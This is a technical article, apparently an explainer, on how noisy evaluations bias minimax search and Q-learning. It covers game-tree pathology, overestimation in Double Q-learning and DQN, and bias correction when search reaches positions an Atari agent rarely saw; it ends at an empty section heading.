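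Suppose a program searches two plies with a noise of 0.1. Move A is worth 0 and leaves the opponent two replies, while move B is worth +0.10 and leaves 30. All replies to a given move are equally good. The opponent's choice lowers A's average score by 0.056, to about −0.06, and B's by 0.204, to about −0.10. The program therefore tends to prefer A, though B is better, because A gives the opponent fewer chances to find an underrated leaf. In a real position most of the 30 replies would be plainly bad, so the gap would be smaller. An odd search depth creates a similar preference for moves that leave the program with many options.

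This distortion can be useful in chess. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Beal and Smith found in 1994 that a chess program whose leaf scores are random numbers plays better when it searches deeper. Its evaluator contains no chess knowledge, so the improvement must come from the shape of the tree. The arithmetic above suggests that this happens because random scores favor positions where the player has many moves and the opponent has few, and in chess the side with more moves usually stands better.

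The bias matters more when the search depth is uneven. With three options everywhere, a move whose leaves come right after the opponent's reply scores −0.85 on average. If the search extends another move by one ply, so that the program chooses last in that branch, that move scores +0.22 on average. Two equal moves then differ by more than one standard deviation of noise, only because one branch ended on an odd ply and the other on an even one. Chess programs routinely extend captures and checks, so their trees mix the two kinds of branch. Sadikov and colleagues listed this mixture as a question for further work.

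### Deeper search that decides worse

Even when the evaluations of all moves are equally biased, errors can change the decision if search makes good and bad moves harder to tell apart. Around 1980, Beal and Nau independently found models in which this happens more often as the program searches deeper, a phenomenon called minimax pathology or game-tree pathology. *Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980) describes an infinite class of trees in which searching deeper makes the choice of move increasingly random.

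In Beal's model, every position is either won or lost, and the evaluator gets each one wrong with a fixed probability $e$, independently of the others. Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau (2018), in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search*, describe how one ply of search affects these errors when each position has two moves.

- If both moves win, the search misjudges the position only when it misreads both, with probability $e^2$.
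- If one move wins and the other loses, it has to misread the winning move and read the losing one correctly, with probability $e(1-e)$.
- If both moves lose, one misreading is enough to make the position look won, so the error is $1-(1-e)^2$.

With $e=10\%$ these come to 1%, 9% and 19%. Search helps in won positions and hurts in lost ones, where mistaking any losing move for a winning one makes the position look won. The overall effect depends on how common each type of position is. In a tree with two moves at every position, both players have a fair chance of winning at every depth only if 38.2% of positions are lost for the player to move. The next table applies the formulas repeatedly to such a tree. Its last column gives the chance of picking the wrong move when one wins and the other loses, after searching the stated number of plies below each.

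| Plies | Lost positions scored as won | Won positions scored as lost | All positions misjudged | Wrong move chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 19.0% | 7.1% | 11.7% | 13.1% |
| 2 | 13.7% | 14.3% | 14.1% | 14.0% |
| 3 | 26.6% | 9.4% | 16.0% | 18.0% |
| 4 | 18.0% | 20.1% | 19.3% | 19.0% |

The second and third columns show the odd-even effect, where odd depths are much too optimistic for the player to move and even depths are slightly too pessimistic. But the last column rises at every step, and removing the optimism would not stop the rise. *Minimax Pathology and Real Number Minimax Model* notes that the error in Beal's model tends to 50%, which is no better than chance.

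One objection is that real evaluators become more accurate as the end of the game approaches, which benefits deeper search. Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, tested this on a game that Judea Pearl had devised for other purposes. The board is a grid filled at random with ones and zeros. The first player cuts it in half vertically and discards one half, the second does the same horizontally, and they alternate until one square is left. If it holds a one, the player who moved last wins. Nau's evaluator counts the remaining ones, and it becomes much more accurate as the game goes on. Looking one ply ahead, it finds the winning move 59% of the time with 15 moves left and 95% with three left.

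The game is pathological all the same. Nau compared it with a second game that has the same rules but a different starting board. In that version each branch of the tree receives +1 or −1 at random, and a final square holds a one if the numbers on the path to it add up to more than zero. Positions that share most of their path therefore have similar prospects. These are the chances of a correct decision with 14 moves left:

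| Search depth | Independent squares | Similar siblings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.1% | 87.7% |
| 4 | 58.0% | 92.2% |
| 8 | 56.2% | 95.9% |
| 12 | 50.1% | 98.1% |

The first column comes from exact calculation and the second from 3,200 simulated games. A search to depth 13 is deep enough to play either game perfectly, so the decline in the first game stops abruptly just before the end.

Having more moves per position can make the problem worse. Nau (1983), in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, proved a theorem about evaluators that give every position at least some minimum chance of the top score, and whose scores depend on each other only to a limited extent. If every position has enough moves, the probability that all the root moves tie on the top score approaches 1 as the search deepens, and the program has to choose at random. Nau notes that neither of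 the two board-splitting games meets all the theorem's conditions, so their behaviour had to be determined by simulation. In the random-board game with six moves left, searching four plies instead of one raised the share of correct decisions from 81% to 83% with two options per move, but lowered it from 64% to 58% with five. In the game with similar siblings, the deeper search raised the share from 97% to almost 100% with five options.

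Sadikov and colleagues proposed that selection bias explains why earlier models showed no benefit from search. That is a good explanation for models that judged search by the accuracy of the backed-up values, as Beal's first analysis did. It doesn't explain Nau's results, which count correct decisions. A constant shift in the values doesn't change that count, so something other than the bias must cause the decline Nau found.

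### Similar siblings, traps and graded scores

Chess programs had been getting stronger with deeper search for years, so the models had to be missing some feature of chess. In 1982, both Beal and the team of Bratko and Gams argued that the missing feature was that neighbouring positions in a real game tend to have the same true value. If a player is winning easily, most replies and follow-ups keep the win, so a single misjudged leaf is less likely to decide the result. Nau's comparison of the two board-splitting games supports this explanation but doesn't fully isolate the effect of similar siblings. Kaindl observed in *Minimaxing* (1988) that the same evaluator is also more accurate in the game with similar siblings, as the first row of the last table shows.

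Pearl doubted that chess has enough of this similarity, because a blunder can spoil almost any position. Pearl calculated that, with independent values, the evaluator's error would have to fall by more than half with every extra ply to prevent pathology, far more than any real evaluator achieves. Pearl's preferred explanation was traps, which are early and abrupt ends to the game. A search that reaches a checkmate knows the exact value there, and this makes the scores of the positions just above it reliable. *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology* cites a supporting mathematical result, that a pathological tree becomes normal once each position has more than a certain probability of ending the game.

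The argument is hard to apply to chess, however, because chess search trees contain so few finished games. Kaindl cites statistics from the chess program MERLIN at the fourth World Computer Chess Championship, where finished games usually made up less than 0.1% of the positions in a search tree and rarely reached 1%. Deeper search helps even when it reaches no finished games. Kaindl also draws a different conclusion from the remark about stupid moves. A program that searches every legal move spends most of its time on bad ones, so in most of its leaf positions one side is far ahead. One more bad move by that side would not change who is winning.

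The king-and-rook endgame fits neither explanation well. Its neighbouring positions have related values, and White can blunder the rook within two moves, yet the raw accuracy of the backed-up values did not improve. Subtracting the bias largely removes this discrepancy for the better evaluators.

A third explanation does not depend on similar siblings or traps. *Why Minimax Works* (Luštrek, Gams and Bratko, 2005) replaced won and lost with real numbers and gave the evaluator a normally distributed error of constant size. In its model each move changes the value by a limited amount, so positions near an even root are all close to even, while those further down vary more and many are clearly winning or losing. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the evaluator gets the sign wrong 31% of the time for a position worth +0.05, but only about once in 700 for one worth +0.30. Deeper leaves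 are therefore easier to tell apart even though the evaluator is no more precise. This gain alone was enough to outweigh the damage that minimax does and remove the pathology.

Luštrek's *Pathology in heuristic search* gives another reason why minimax reduces random error at each step. If the evaluator underrates the better of two moves, the other move's score can sometimes compensate, because the maximum is never lower than either score. The worse move's score does harm only when it exceeds the better move's score and that score was already high enough. On balance, the parent's score varies less than its children's scores, as in the calculation with two equal moves above.

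The benefit depends on how finely the evaluator grades positions. Minimax discards extreme scores, so an evaluator with only a few possible scores is left with two after some plies, and Beal's model applies again. With more moves per position, the extremes disappear sooner, so the evaluator needs more distinct scores to avoid pathology. A network that outputs a continuous number is well protected against this, unless the program rounds its scores to win, draw or loss before backing them up.

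### Measurements in real games

The best evidence that chess as a whole is not pathological comes from playing strength. Ken Thompson ran a tournament between versions of the program BELLE that differed only in search depth. In the results, which Kaindl reprints, ratings rose from 1091 for a three-ply search to 2320 for eight plies, or about 250 points per ply, and the eight-ply version beat the seven-ply version by 16½ to 3½. However, a tournament measures the average effect of depth over whole games, so the deeper search could still pick a worse move in many individual positions.

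In *When is it better not to look ahead?* (2010), Nau, Luštrek and colleagues looked for such positions. They first used artificial trees to compare the three factors that earlier work had identified. Pathology became more common and more severe as the number of moves per position rose, as the number of distinct scores fell, and as neighbouring positions became less similar. They then studied games where they could determine the correct move. According to Zuckerman and colleagues, deeper search was harmful in between 5.5% and 9.2% of positions in two chess endgames, although it helped overall. In the 8-puzzle, a one-person sliding-tile puzzle, the figure was 19.7%.

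Kalah, an African game of sowing and capturing seeds, was pathological throughout once the number of moves per position was high enough. Zuckerman and colleagues call it the first real game found to behave this way, but the experimenters had changed the rules to suit the analysis. They fixed the length of the game, allowed moves from empty pits so that every position had the same number of options, and dropped the extra turn for ending in the store. The result may therefore not hold for kalah as people play it.

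Zuckerman and colleagues argue that some pathology is unavoidable in any game that both players can win, because such a game must contain positions in which every move loses. Those are the positions where one ply of search raised the error from 10% to 19%. They call this local pathology, and they designed a search that uses the evaluator's direct score where searching deeper would be less reliable. Their derivation assumes that the evaluator gives only two scores and that its errors are independent. They concede that a natural evaluator that misjudges a position is likely to misjudge the positions after it too, so that searching one ply deeper adds fewer new errors and corrects fewer old ones. They also knew of no work on pathology in Monte Carlo tree search, which Nguyen and Ramanujan began to address four years later using artificial games.

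## The same bias in Q-learning

So far the evaluator has stayed fixed during the search. A program can also take maxima over estimates that it is still learning. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, does this at every step, and researchers have studied the resulting overestimation for more than thirty years.

Q-learning estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total reward a program can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and plays as well as possible from then on. After each action the program observes a reward $r$ and the next state $s'$, and adjusts its estimate:

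$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\Big].$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves towards the target, $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The true value of $s'$ is unknown, so the program uses the highest of its estimates there.

Suppose the reward is 0, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and $s'$ offers three actions that are all worth 0 but have estimates of −0.20, +0.05 and +0.15, as in the opening example. The target is +0.135 when it should be 0. A search would only report its inflated score, but a learning program moves $Q(s,a)$ towards +0.135 and stores the result. It then includes that stored value when it takes the maximum to update any state that leads to $s$.

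### The overestimate from one update

The earliest analysis of this effect comes from Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*. They assumed that the next state has $n$ equally good actions and that each estimate has an independent error, uniformly distributed between $-\varepsilon$ and $+\varepsilon$. Write each error as $\varepsilon(2u-1)$, where $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. All $n$ values of $u$ fall below $y$ with probability $y^n$, so the largest has density $ny^{n-1}$ and mean

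$$\int_0^1 y\,n\,y^{n-1}\,dy=\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

The average of the largest error is therefore

$$c=\varepsilon\left(\frac{2n}{n+1}-1\right)=\varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1},$$

and the target is too high by $\gamma c$. The overestimate before discounting is $\varepsilon/3$ for two actions, $2\varepsilon/3$ for five and $0.94\varepsilon$ for 30. A uniform error has a standard deviation of $\varepsilon/\sqrt3$, so five actions give 1.15 standard deviations, almost the same as the 1.16 for normal errors. With 30 actions the figure is 1.62 instead of 2.04, because a uniform error can never exceed 1.73 standard deviations.

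As with normal errors, the bias is largest when the actions are equally good. If the best action leads the next by more than $2\varepsilon$, their error ranges don't overlap and the bias is zero. Thrun and Schwartz expected the bias to be near zero in games, since a position often has few good moves. That is plausible for a position with a forced recapture, but much less so for a quiet drawn one, where a dozen moves may hold the draw. They did the analysis partly because of their own difficulties with learning in chess.

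### Long episodes need very accurate estimates

A small overestimate can reverse the order of two actions if their true values are close. Thrun and Schwartz analysed this for a task where the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal. The correct values along the best path are then powers of $\gamma$, and the values must rise towards the goal for the program to follow that path.

Suppose the program has learned every value on a path of length $L$ correctly except the one at the start. That value should be $\gamma^L$, and the next one is $\gamma^{L-1}$. An update that overestimates by $\gamma c$ keeps them in the right order only if

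$$\gamma^{L-1}-\gamma^L\ge\gamma c,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \gamma^{L-2}(1-\gamma)\ge c.$$

If $\gamma$ is close to 1, neighbouring values hardly differ, and if it is much lower, the discounted reward is almost zero at the start of the path. The left side is largest at $\gamma=(L-2)/(L-1)$, where it is roughly $1/(eL)$ for long paths. For 60 steps, the maximum is 0.0063. With five actions, $c=2\varepsilon/3$, so $\varepsilon$ must stay below 0.00943, less than 1% of the reward. Halving the path to 30 steps roughly doubles this limit, to 0.019.

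If every update along the path overestimates by the full amount, the condition becomes $\gamma\le1/(1+c)$. With five actions and $\varepsilon=0.1$, Q-learning should then fail for any discount factor above 0.9375.

These limits describe an average case in an unfavourable environment. Thrun and Schwartz assumed that errors are independent, but conceded that real errors generally aren't. The limits also depend on discounting. A chess program that counts a win as +1 however late it comes doesn't discount, so the figure of 0.00943 doesn't apply to it, though it still overestimates the maximum.

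The experiments showed the predicted failure. A simulated robot had to choose among five actions to get past an obstacle and reach a goal. Even with the best of six learning methods, it failed completely once the discount factor reached 0.98. With one of the weaker methods, the learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no true value in the task can exceed 1.

### Choosing with one estimate and scoring with another

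Taking the maximum uses the same number to choose an action and to value it. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) separates these two steps. The method randomly divides the samples for each action into sets A and B and computes an average from each. It then chooses the action $k$ with the highest A average and reports that action's B average.

The B samples had no influence on the choice, so on average the B score equals the true value of whichever action A picked:

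$$E[x^B_k]=E[\mu_k]\le\max_i\mu_i.$$

The inequality is strict whenever A sometimes picks an inferior action. The double estimator has no selection bias for the value of the chosen action, but it underestimates the value of the best action by exactly the average loss from wrong choices. Q-learning uses the estimate for the value of the best action, which is why van Hasselt describes the method as one that can underestimate. If all actions are equally good, no choice is wrong and the estimator is unbiased in both senses.

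If two moves are worth +0.10 and 0, and each has 100 playouts that return +1 or −1, the higher of the two averages is +0.12 on average. Suppose each move's playouts are instead split into sets A and B of 50, with A used to choose the move and B to score it. The chosen move is then the better one 69% of the time, and its B score averages +0.07, which is right for the chosen move but 0.03 below the value of the better move. The split also makes the choice less reliable, because using all 100 playouts would find the better move 76% of the time. A program can avoid this by using both sets to choose the move it plays and the split only for the values it stores.

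Double Q-learning keeps two tables of estimates, $Q^A$ and $Q^B$. Each new experience updates one of them, picked at random. When it is $Q^A$'s turn, the target is

$$r+\gamma\,Q^B\big(s',\arg\max_{a'}Q^A(s',a')\big),$$

and the roles swap for $Q^B$. The tables must learn from separate experiences, because otherwise their errors would agree and the second opinion would be worth little.

Van Hasselt tested this on roulette. The program could place any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all with an expected loss of 5.3 cents, or walk away for a payoff of $0. Each bet led back to the same table, and the discount factor was 0.95. After 100,000 rounds in which it updated every action, ordinary Q-learning with a learning rate of $1/n$ valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67, so the program wrongly preferred betting to walking away. A learning rate that fell more slowly reduced the values to about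 $9.60, and double Q-learning approached the true values much sooner.

The 170 values lay within four cents of each other, so by the end taking the maximum added very little to the estimates. The $22 was left over from early updates. If all bets share an excess $e$, the target contains $0.95e$, and the $n$th update, with learning rate $1/n$, multiplies the excess by $1-0.05/n$. Halving the excess therefore takes about a million times as many updates as the program has already made.

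A second test used a small maze with random rewards of −12 or +10 per step. Double Q-learning earned much better rewards, but after 10,000 steps its estimate of the starting state's value was hardly more accurate than ordinary Q-learning's. As in the king-and-rook endgame, decisions improved even though the values remained inaccurate.

Changing how the program explores does not remove the overestimation. *ADDQ* (2025) considers a simple task in which one state offers several actions with identically distributed random rewards. It derives a minimum overestimation that holds for every exploration rule that tries the actions often enough.

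### Overestimation in Atari games

This bias can arise without random rewards. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016) fitted polynomials to exact values at a few sampled states, using different samples for each of ten equally good actions. Although the samples contained no noise, approximation error put the highest of the ten curves above the true value almost everywhere. A more flexible polynomial matched the samples better but overestimated more between them.

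They also proved a lower bound that doesn't assume independent errors. Suppose $m$ actions have the same true value, and their errors $\varepsilon_a$ add up to zero and have mean square $C$. Let $M$ be the largest error. The numbers $M-\varepsilon_a$ are never negative and add up to $mM$, so the sum of their squares is at most $(mM)^2$. Multiplying out the squares gives $mM^2+mC\le m^2M^2$, and hence

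$$M\ge\sqrt{\frac{C}{m-1}}.$$

The bound is reached when one action is badly underrated and all the others are slightly overrated by the same amount. For 30 moves with a root-mean-square error of 0.1, it guarantees an overestimate of at least 0.019. This is far below the 0.20 for independent normal errors, but the bound holds for any pattern of errors that are not all zero.

The main experiments used DQN, a Q-learning program that plays Atari games from the screen image with a deep neural network. To keep its targets stable, DQN computes them with an older copy of the network, called the target network, which it refreshes every 10,000 steps. The only change in Van Hasselt and colleagues' version, Double DQN, is that the current network chooses the action and the target network scores it.

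"Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" compared DQN's value estimates with the rewards its trained policies collected, and found overestimation in all 49 games. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the estimates became extreme, and scores dropped as the overestimation set in. The next table gives the results for DQN and Double DQN on a scale where random play is 0% and a human player is 100%.

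| Test | Measure | DQN | Double DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard starts, 5 minutes | median | 93.5% | 114.7% |
| Standard starts, 5 minutes | mean | 241.1% | 330.3% |
| Starts from human games, 30 minutes | median | 47.5% | 88.4% |
| Starts from human games, 30 minutes | mean | 122.0% | 273.1% |

The gains were uneven, with scores rising from 233% to 617% in Road Runner but falling from 63% to 21% in Centipede. In Pong, DQN played optimally even though its value estimates were slightly too high. Overestimates do harm when they differ between states and then spread through the targets.

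### Adjusting the bias with several estimates

Double DQN offers no way to set the size of the correction. Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, keep $N$ estimates of each action, take the lowest of the $N$, and then choose the action whose lowest estimate is highest. For $M$ equally good actions with uniform errors between $-\tau$ and $+\tau$, the average error of the target is

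$$\gamma\tau\,(1-2t),\qquad t=\prod_{k=1}^{M}\frac{k}{k+1/N}.$$

With $N=1$ this is the 1993 formula again. The values below, calculated from the formula, leave out the discount factor.

| Estimates per action | Bias with 5 actions, in units of τ | Bias with 30 actions, in units of τ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.67 | +0.94 |
| 2 | +0.26 | +0.68 |
| 3 | 0.00 | +0.43 |
| 5 | −0.30 | +0.07 |
| 8 | −0.52 | −0.23 |

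Three estimates almost exactly cancel the bias for five equally good actions, but 30 such actions require five or six. No single number of estimates $N$ therefore suits every state in a game where the number of good moves varies. The estimates also share the available data, so each becomes noisier as $N$ grows. The table leaves out this effect because it holds the noise fixed.

A two-ply search also computes a maximum over minima, so the formula gives the average root score for a drawn position with $M$ moves and $N$ replies to each, if the leaf errors are uniform and independent. For three moves and three replies, the average is −0.27 standard deviations, close to the −0.22 for normal errors. In a game, the minimum comes from the opponent's choice and requires no extra estimates, but the rules determine the number of replies.

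Overestimation sometimes helps learning. Lan and colleagues built a task in which one action leads to a state with eight randomly rewarded options. When those options were worth taking on average, ordinary Q-learning found the best policy fastest because overestimating their value led it to try them more often, while double Q-learning settled on a worse policy. When the options were worth avoiding, double Q-learning was fastest. They also point out that averaging a finite number of estimates reduces the bias but cannot remove it, since the average of several overestimates is still too high.

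### How much overestimation remains

Double DQN's two networks are not independent, because one is an old copy of the other. Suppose both networks have normal errors with equal variance, and that their errors for the same action have correlation $\kappa$, while errors for different actions are independent. If the choosing network's error is $e$, the scoring network's error averages $\kappa e$, so its score for the chosen action is too high on average by $\kappa$ times the original selection bias. A correlation of 0.8 leaves 80% of the bias. All of it remains immediately after each refresh, when the networks are identical.

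Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, returned to the 2010 method and trained two sets of estimates, using each to score the actions chosen with the other. In their preferred version, one network with shared inner layers outputs both sets, and each set is trained on different batches from the same store of experience. This version outperformed Double DQN in 47 of 57 Atari games.

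Overestimation decreased as separation increased. Double DQN overestimated most. The version with shared layers usually overestimated slightly less, so much of the error seems to come from what the two outputs share. Giving each output its own store of experience reduced the overestimation further, and two entirely separate networks mostly underestimated. However, more separation also made learning less reliable. Separate networks with separate stores played poorly in almost all of the 11 games in that test. Nagarajan and colleagues also say their results do not show that the reduced overestimation caused the higher scores.

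Xue, Kudenko and Khosla (2026), in *Towards unbiased action value estimation in reinforcement learning*, study QV-learning, an older method that has no maximum in its update. It also learns $V(s)$, the value of each state under the mixture of actions the program has taken there, and uses $r+\gamma V(s')$ as the target for every action. In a small test, one choice led to 20 options with an average reward of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. Q-learning overrated that choice, double Q-learning overrated it only briefly, and QV-learning never did. With 100 options, Q-learning became much worse and QV-learning hardly changed. Q-learning's overestimation disappeared when there was no randomness in the rewards or the stored values.

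Xue and colleagues' own method, which extends QV-learning to deep neural networks, matched or beat seven alternatives on ten Atari games. The evidence about its bias there is weaker, because they infer it from the method's lower value estimates and higher scores rather than by comparing those estimates with the rewards that followed. A target based on past actions also includes the program's mistakes, as a mean backup does in tree search.

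Double DQN still leaves some estimation error and depends on the quality of the target, according to the overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), published ten years after the method.

### Learning and search compared

Q-learning takes one maximum per update, over the actions in the next state, while a minimax search takes one at every position where the program is to move.

Unlike search, Q-learning also writes the result into its estimates, where it becomes part of later targets. A search passes the result up the tree while the evaluator's weights stay fixed, and the scores are no longer needed once the program has moved. The root score of a minimax search is a copy of one leaf score, so its error can't exceed the largest error among the leaves. Q-learning has no such limit, as the $22 bets and the robot's impossible values show.

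In a one-player task with three equally good actions at each of four steps, a search scores 81 leaves, and the highest error averages 2.4 standard deviations. If a learning program stores a fresh error of the same size at every step, it adds an average of 0.85 standard deviations per step, for a total of 3.4 without discounting. As depth increases, the search error grows ever more slowly, while the learning error grows in proportion to depth. In an endless task, a constant overestimate of $b$ at each step, before discounting, builds up to $\gamma b/(1-\gamma)$, or $99b$ at a discount factor of 0.99.

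Alternating moves prevent most of this. If a two-player program learns values from the perspective of the side to move, each update flips the sign, and the average stored error $e$ settles where $e=-\gamma(e+b)$. With $\gamma$ close to 1, the stored values are about $b/2$ too low and their maximum is about $b/2$ too high. This is a second reason to expect less trouble in games than in the robot task, and it applies even in quiet drawn positions, where the shortage of good moves does not.

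A program that combines search with learning can still create a feedback loop if it trains its evaluator on backed-up search scores, because inflated scores then become training targets. AlphaZero avoided this by training its network's position evaluations on the final results of its games. If a search uses a trained Q-function as its evaluator, it starts with any overestimates that remain from training.

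The remedies from Q-learning need different things from a search, depending on whether it evaluates leaves with playouts or with a fixed network.

| Remedy | With random playouts | With a fixed network |
|---|---|---|
| Choose with one estimate, score with another | Divide the playouts into two sets | Needs a second network with different errors |
| Lowest of N estimates, then the maximum | Divide the playouts into N sets | Needs N networks, and an N suited to the number of good moves |
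| Average several estimates | Same effect as more playouts | Needs several networks, and errors they share remain |
| Use real outcomes in place of estimates | Playouts already do, but for weak play | Works only where the search reaches finished games |
| Subtract an estimate of the bias | Noise follows from the number of playouts | Needs a measurement of the evaluator's errors |

Two snapshots from one training run are a poor substitute for separately trained networks because they share much of their error, as Double DQN's online and target networks do. With $\kappa=0.8$, a second network would double the computation needed to evaluate each leaf but remove only a fifth of the selection bias.

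If only the reported score matters, one network can run the entire minimax search, and the second needs to score only the leaf whose value reached the root. If the two networks' errors are independent, the second score is unbiased for that leaf. It may still be wrong for the root position, because errors in the first network can make the search select the wrong reply.

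## Search that reaches positions the evaluator was not trained on

Most of the calculations so far used the same typical error size for every leaf. A trained evaluator's typical error varies between positions because its training data cover some much better than others. A network that learns from its own games trains mostly on positions that good play reaches, but a search also scores positions that follow moves the trained player rarely makes.

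*Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) describes how AlphaZero adds some variety to its training games by randomly perturbing the move probabilities that guide its search and picking some moves at random near the start of a game. But every game begins from the initial position, so few games continue from a blunder such as losing a queen at move 40, even though a search at move 40 routinely considers such blunders.

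Suppose that in one type of position the trained player picks move A 98 times in 100, and B and C once each. If the evaluator's error shrank with the square root of the number of examples, as a playout average's does, its scores after B and C would be about ten times as noisy as its score after A. The real difference is smaller because networks generalise between similar positions. But picking the highest score still favours noisy options, which here are moves the player has learned to avoid, usually for good reason.

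### Exact lookahead that lowered Atari scores

Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021), in *Improve Agents without Retraining*, tested what happens when a search is added to a player that learned without one. They used published Atari agents trained on 50 million frames with Rainbow, a descendant of DQN that combines several improvements. Such an agent normally plays the action with the highest estimated value. The experiment gave it an exhaustive search, which tried every sequence of actions in an Atari emulator and scored each first action $a$ by

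$$\hat Q_d(s,a)=\max_{a_1,\dots,a_d}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{d-1}\gamma^t r_t+\gamma^d\,\hat Q(s_d,a_d)\Big].$$

Here $d$ is the search depth, $r_t$ are the rewards along the way, and $\hat Q(s_d,a_d)$ is the network's estimate at the end of the sequence. The emulator supplied the exact states and rewards, so any error came from the network.

In many games and at many depths, the search lowered the agent's score, sometimes to the level of random play, even though more information about the future should help. The largest drops came at depth 1.

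A frame from Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play, illustrates the failure. The ball is dropping and the correct action is Left. The network's direct estimates at the root rank Left highest. At depth 1, the search instead uses the network to score the positions that the four actions lead to. The position after Left gets the lowest values, so the search plays Right.

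A low value after Left is reasonable, because the agent is close to losing the ball even after its best action. The other three positions should score lower still. But the trained policy nearly always moved left here, so the network had been trained on few positions like them. Hallak and colleagues explain that its estimates for them drifted towards a higher average. The network would therefore overrate those three positions even if nobody selected the highest score, and selecting it adds to the overestimate.

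### How often the search overruled the trained policy

Hallak and colleagues also found that the policy and the one-step search chose the same action in 18% of states in Breakout and 1.96% in Frostbite. A random choice would match the policy more often, in 25% of states in Breakout, which has four actions, and 5.6% in Frostbite, which has 18.

To check whether the network was less reliable on unfamiliar actions, they measured its Bellman error $\delta(s,a)$, which is the Q-learning target for an action minus the network's estimate. If the network values an action at 2.0, but the reward plus the discounted value of the next state is 1.4, the Bellman error is −0.6. Training reduces this error on the states and actions the agent encounters in play. Over 200 episodes, the other actions had 1.5 times the average error of the policy's own actions in Breakout, and twice the average error in Frostbite.

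Differences of this size can push agreement below chance. If all actions were equally good, and their scores had independent normal errors with sizes in the same ratios as the Bellman errors, the policy's own action would score highest about 20% of the time in Breakout and 0.5% in Frostbite. The measured figures are in the same range, though real actions are not all equally good.

### The bias gap between familiar and unfamiliar actions

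To work out how large a handicap the policy's own action faces, Hallak and colleagues make two assumptions:

- The network's estimate at each leaf has a normal error that averages zero. Its standard deviation is $\sigma_o$ if the first action was the policy's own, and a larger $\sigma_e$ if it was any other.
- All leaves below the policy's own action have the same true value, and the rewards on the way to them are the same. The leaves below all other actions likewise share one true value and one total reward.

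The second assumption is a deliberate worst case, since neither rewards nor true values help distinguish leaves in the same group. The calculation also treats all errors as independent.

With $A$ actions per state, $A^{d-1}$ leaves lie below the policy's action and $A^d-A^{d-1}$ below the others. The highest of $n$ normal errors averages roughly $\sigma(\sqrt{2\ln n}-\tfrac12)$, which is the upper bound from the earlier table minus half a standard deviation. Rounding the larger group up to $A^d$ leaves and subtracting one bias from the other gives

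$$B_e-B_o\approx\sqrt{2\ln A}\,\big(\sigma_e\sqrt d-\sigma_o\sqrt{d-1}\big)-\frac{\sigma_e-\sigma_o}{2}.$$

With 18 actions, as in Frostbite, a search depth of 3, $\sigma_o=1$ and $\sigma_e=2$, the policy's own action leads to 324 leaves, and the highest of their scores is too high by about 2.9. The other 17 actions lead to 5,508 leaves with twice the noise, and their highest score is too high by about 7.3. The difference is 4.4, or 4.3 with a discount factor of 0.99. On average, the search will therefore prefer another action unless the policy's own is truly better by more than four standard deviations of its noise.

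Most of this gap comes from the uneven noise. With $\sigma_e=\sigma_o=1$, the gap would be only 0.8 and would come from the other actions having more leaves. Shared error shrinks the gap, and neighbouring Atari states look so alike that their errors must be partly shared. If the correlation between any two leaf errors were 0.9, the gap would fall from 4.4 to 1.4. The formula is unreliable at depth 1, where the policy's action has a single leaf and therefore no selection bias. With the same uneven noise, it gives a gap of 4.3 instead of the correct 3.6.

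Hallak and colleagues expect the problem to fade in deep trees because $\gamma^d$ eventually shrinks faster than $\sqrt d$ grows. With a discount factor of 0.99, that happens only beyond a depth of about 50, so it cannot explain why a one-step search did the most damage among searches of one to four steps. That result fits better with another part of their analysis, that the highest of many scores varies less than the highest of a few. Once the bias is removed, a real difference between actions therefore stands out more clearly in a larger tree.

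### A correction based on the Bellman error

Their remedy, Bellman-Corrected Tree Search, subtracts the discounted gap $\gamma^d(B_e-B_o)$ from the score of every action except the policy's own. It estimates the noise from the Bellman error by treating the network's estimates at depths 0 and 1 as two samples of the same value. The variance of two samples is half their squared difference, so $\delta/\sqrt2$ takes the place of $\sigma$:

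$$\sqrt{\ln A}\,\big(\delta_e\sqrt d-\delta_o\sqrt{d-1}\big)-\frac{\delta_e-\delta_o}{\sqrt8}.$$

Here $\delta_o$ is the size of the Bellman error for the policy's action at the root, and $\delta_e$ is the average size for the other actions. The search already computes these values, so the correction adds almost no computation.

Under the two assumptions, Hallak and colleagues bound the probability that the corrected search picks the worse group of actions. In the example above, if the two groups truly differ by 2, the bound is 26% at depth 2, 19% at depth 3 and 15% at depth 4, ignoring discounting.

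The corrected search beat plain Rainbow at depth 1 and improved with every further step in all the games tested. At depth 4 it more than doubled Rainbow's scores, and in BeamRider it scored about five times as high. Uncorrected search did worse than corrected search at every depth in every game except Asteroids, where the two did equally well. Omitting the correction lowered scores most in Frostbite, which has 18 actions. These comparisons use median scores over 200 episodes.

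However, in these tests Hallak and colleagues multiplied the correction derived above by a constant, which they chose by trying several values. The results are therefore stronger evidence for penalizing unfamiliar actions than for the formula that sets the size of the penalty.

The Bellman error also does not reveal mistakes that the network makes consistently. If the network overrates a state and the next state by the same amount, the two estimates agree and $\delta$ is small. The correction fixes the choice of action but not the reported value. It lowers the bias of the other actions to that of the policy's own action, so in the example the best score on each side is still about 2.9 too high.

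### Agents that trained with the search

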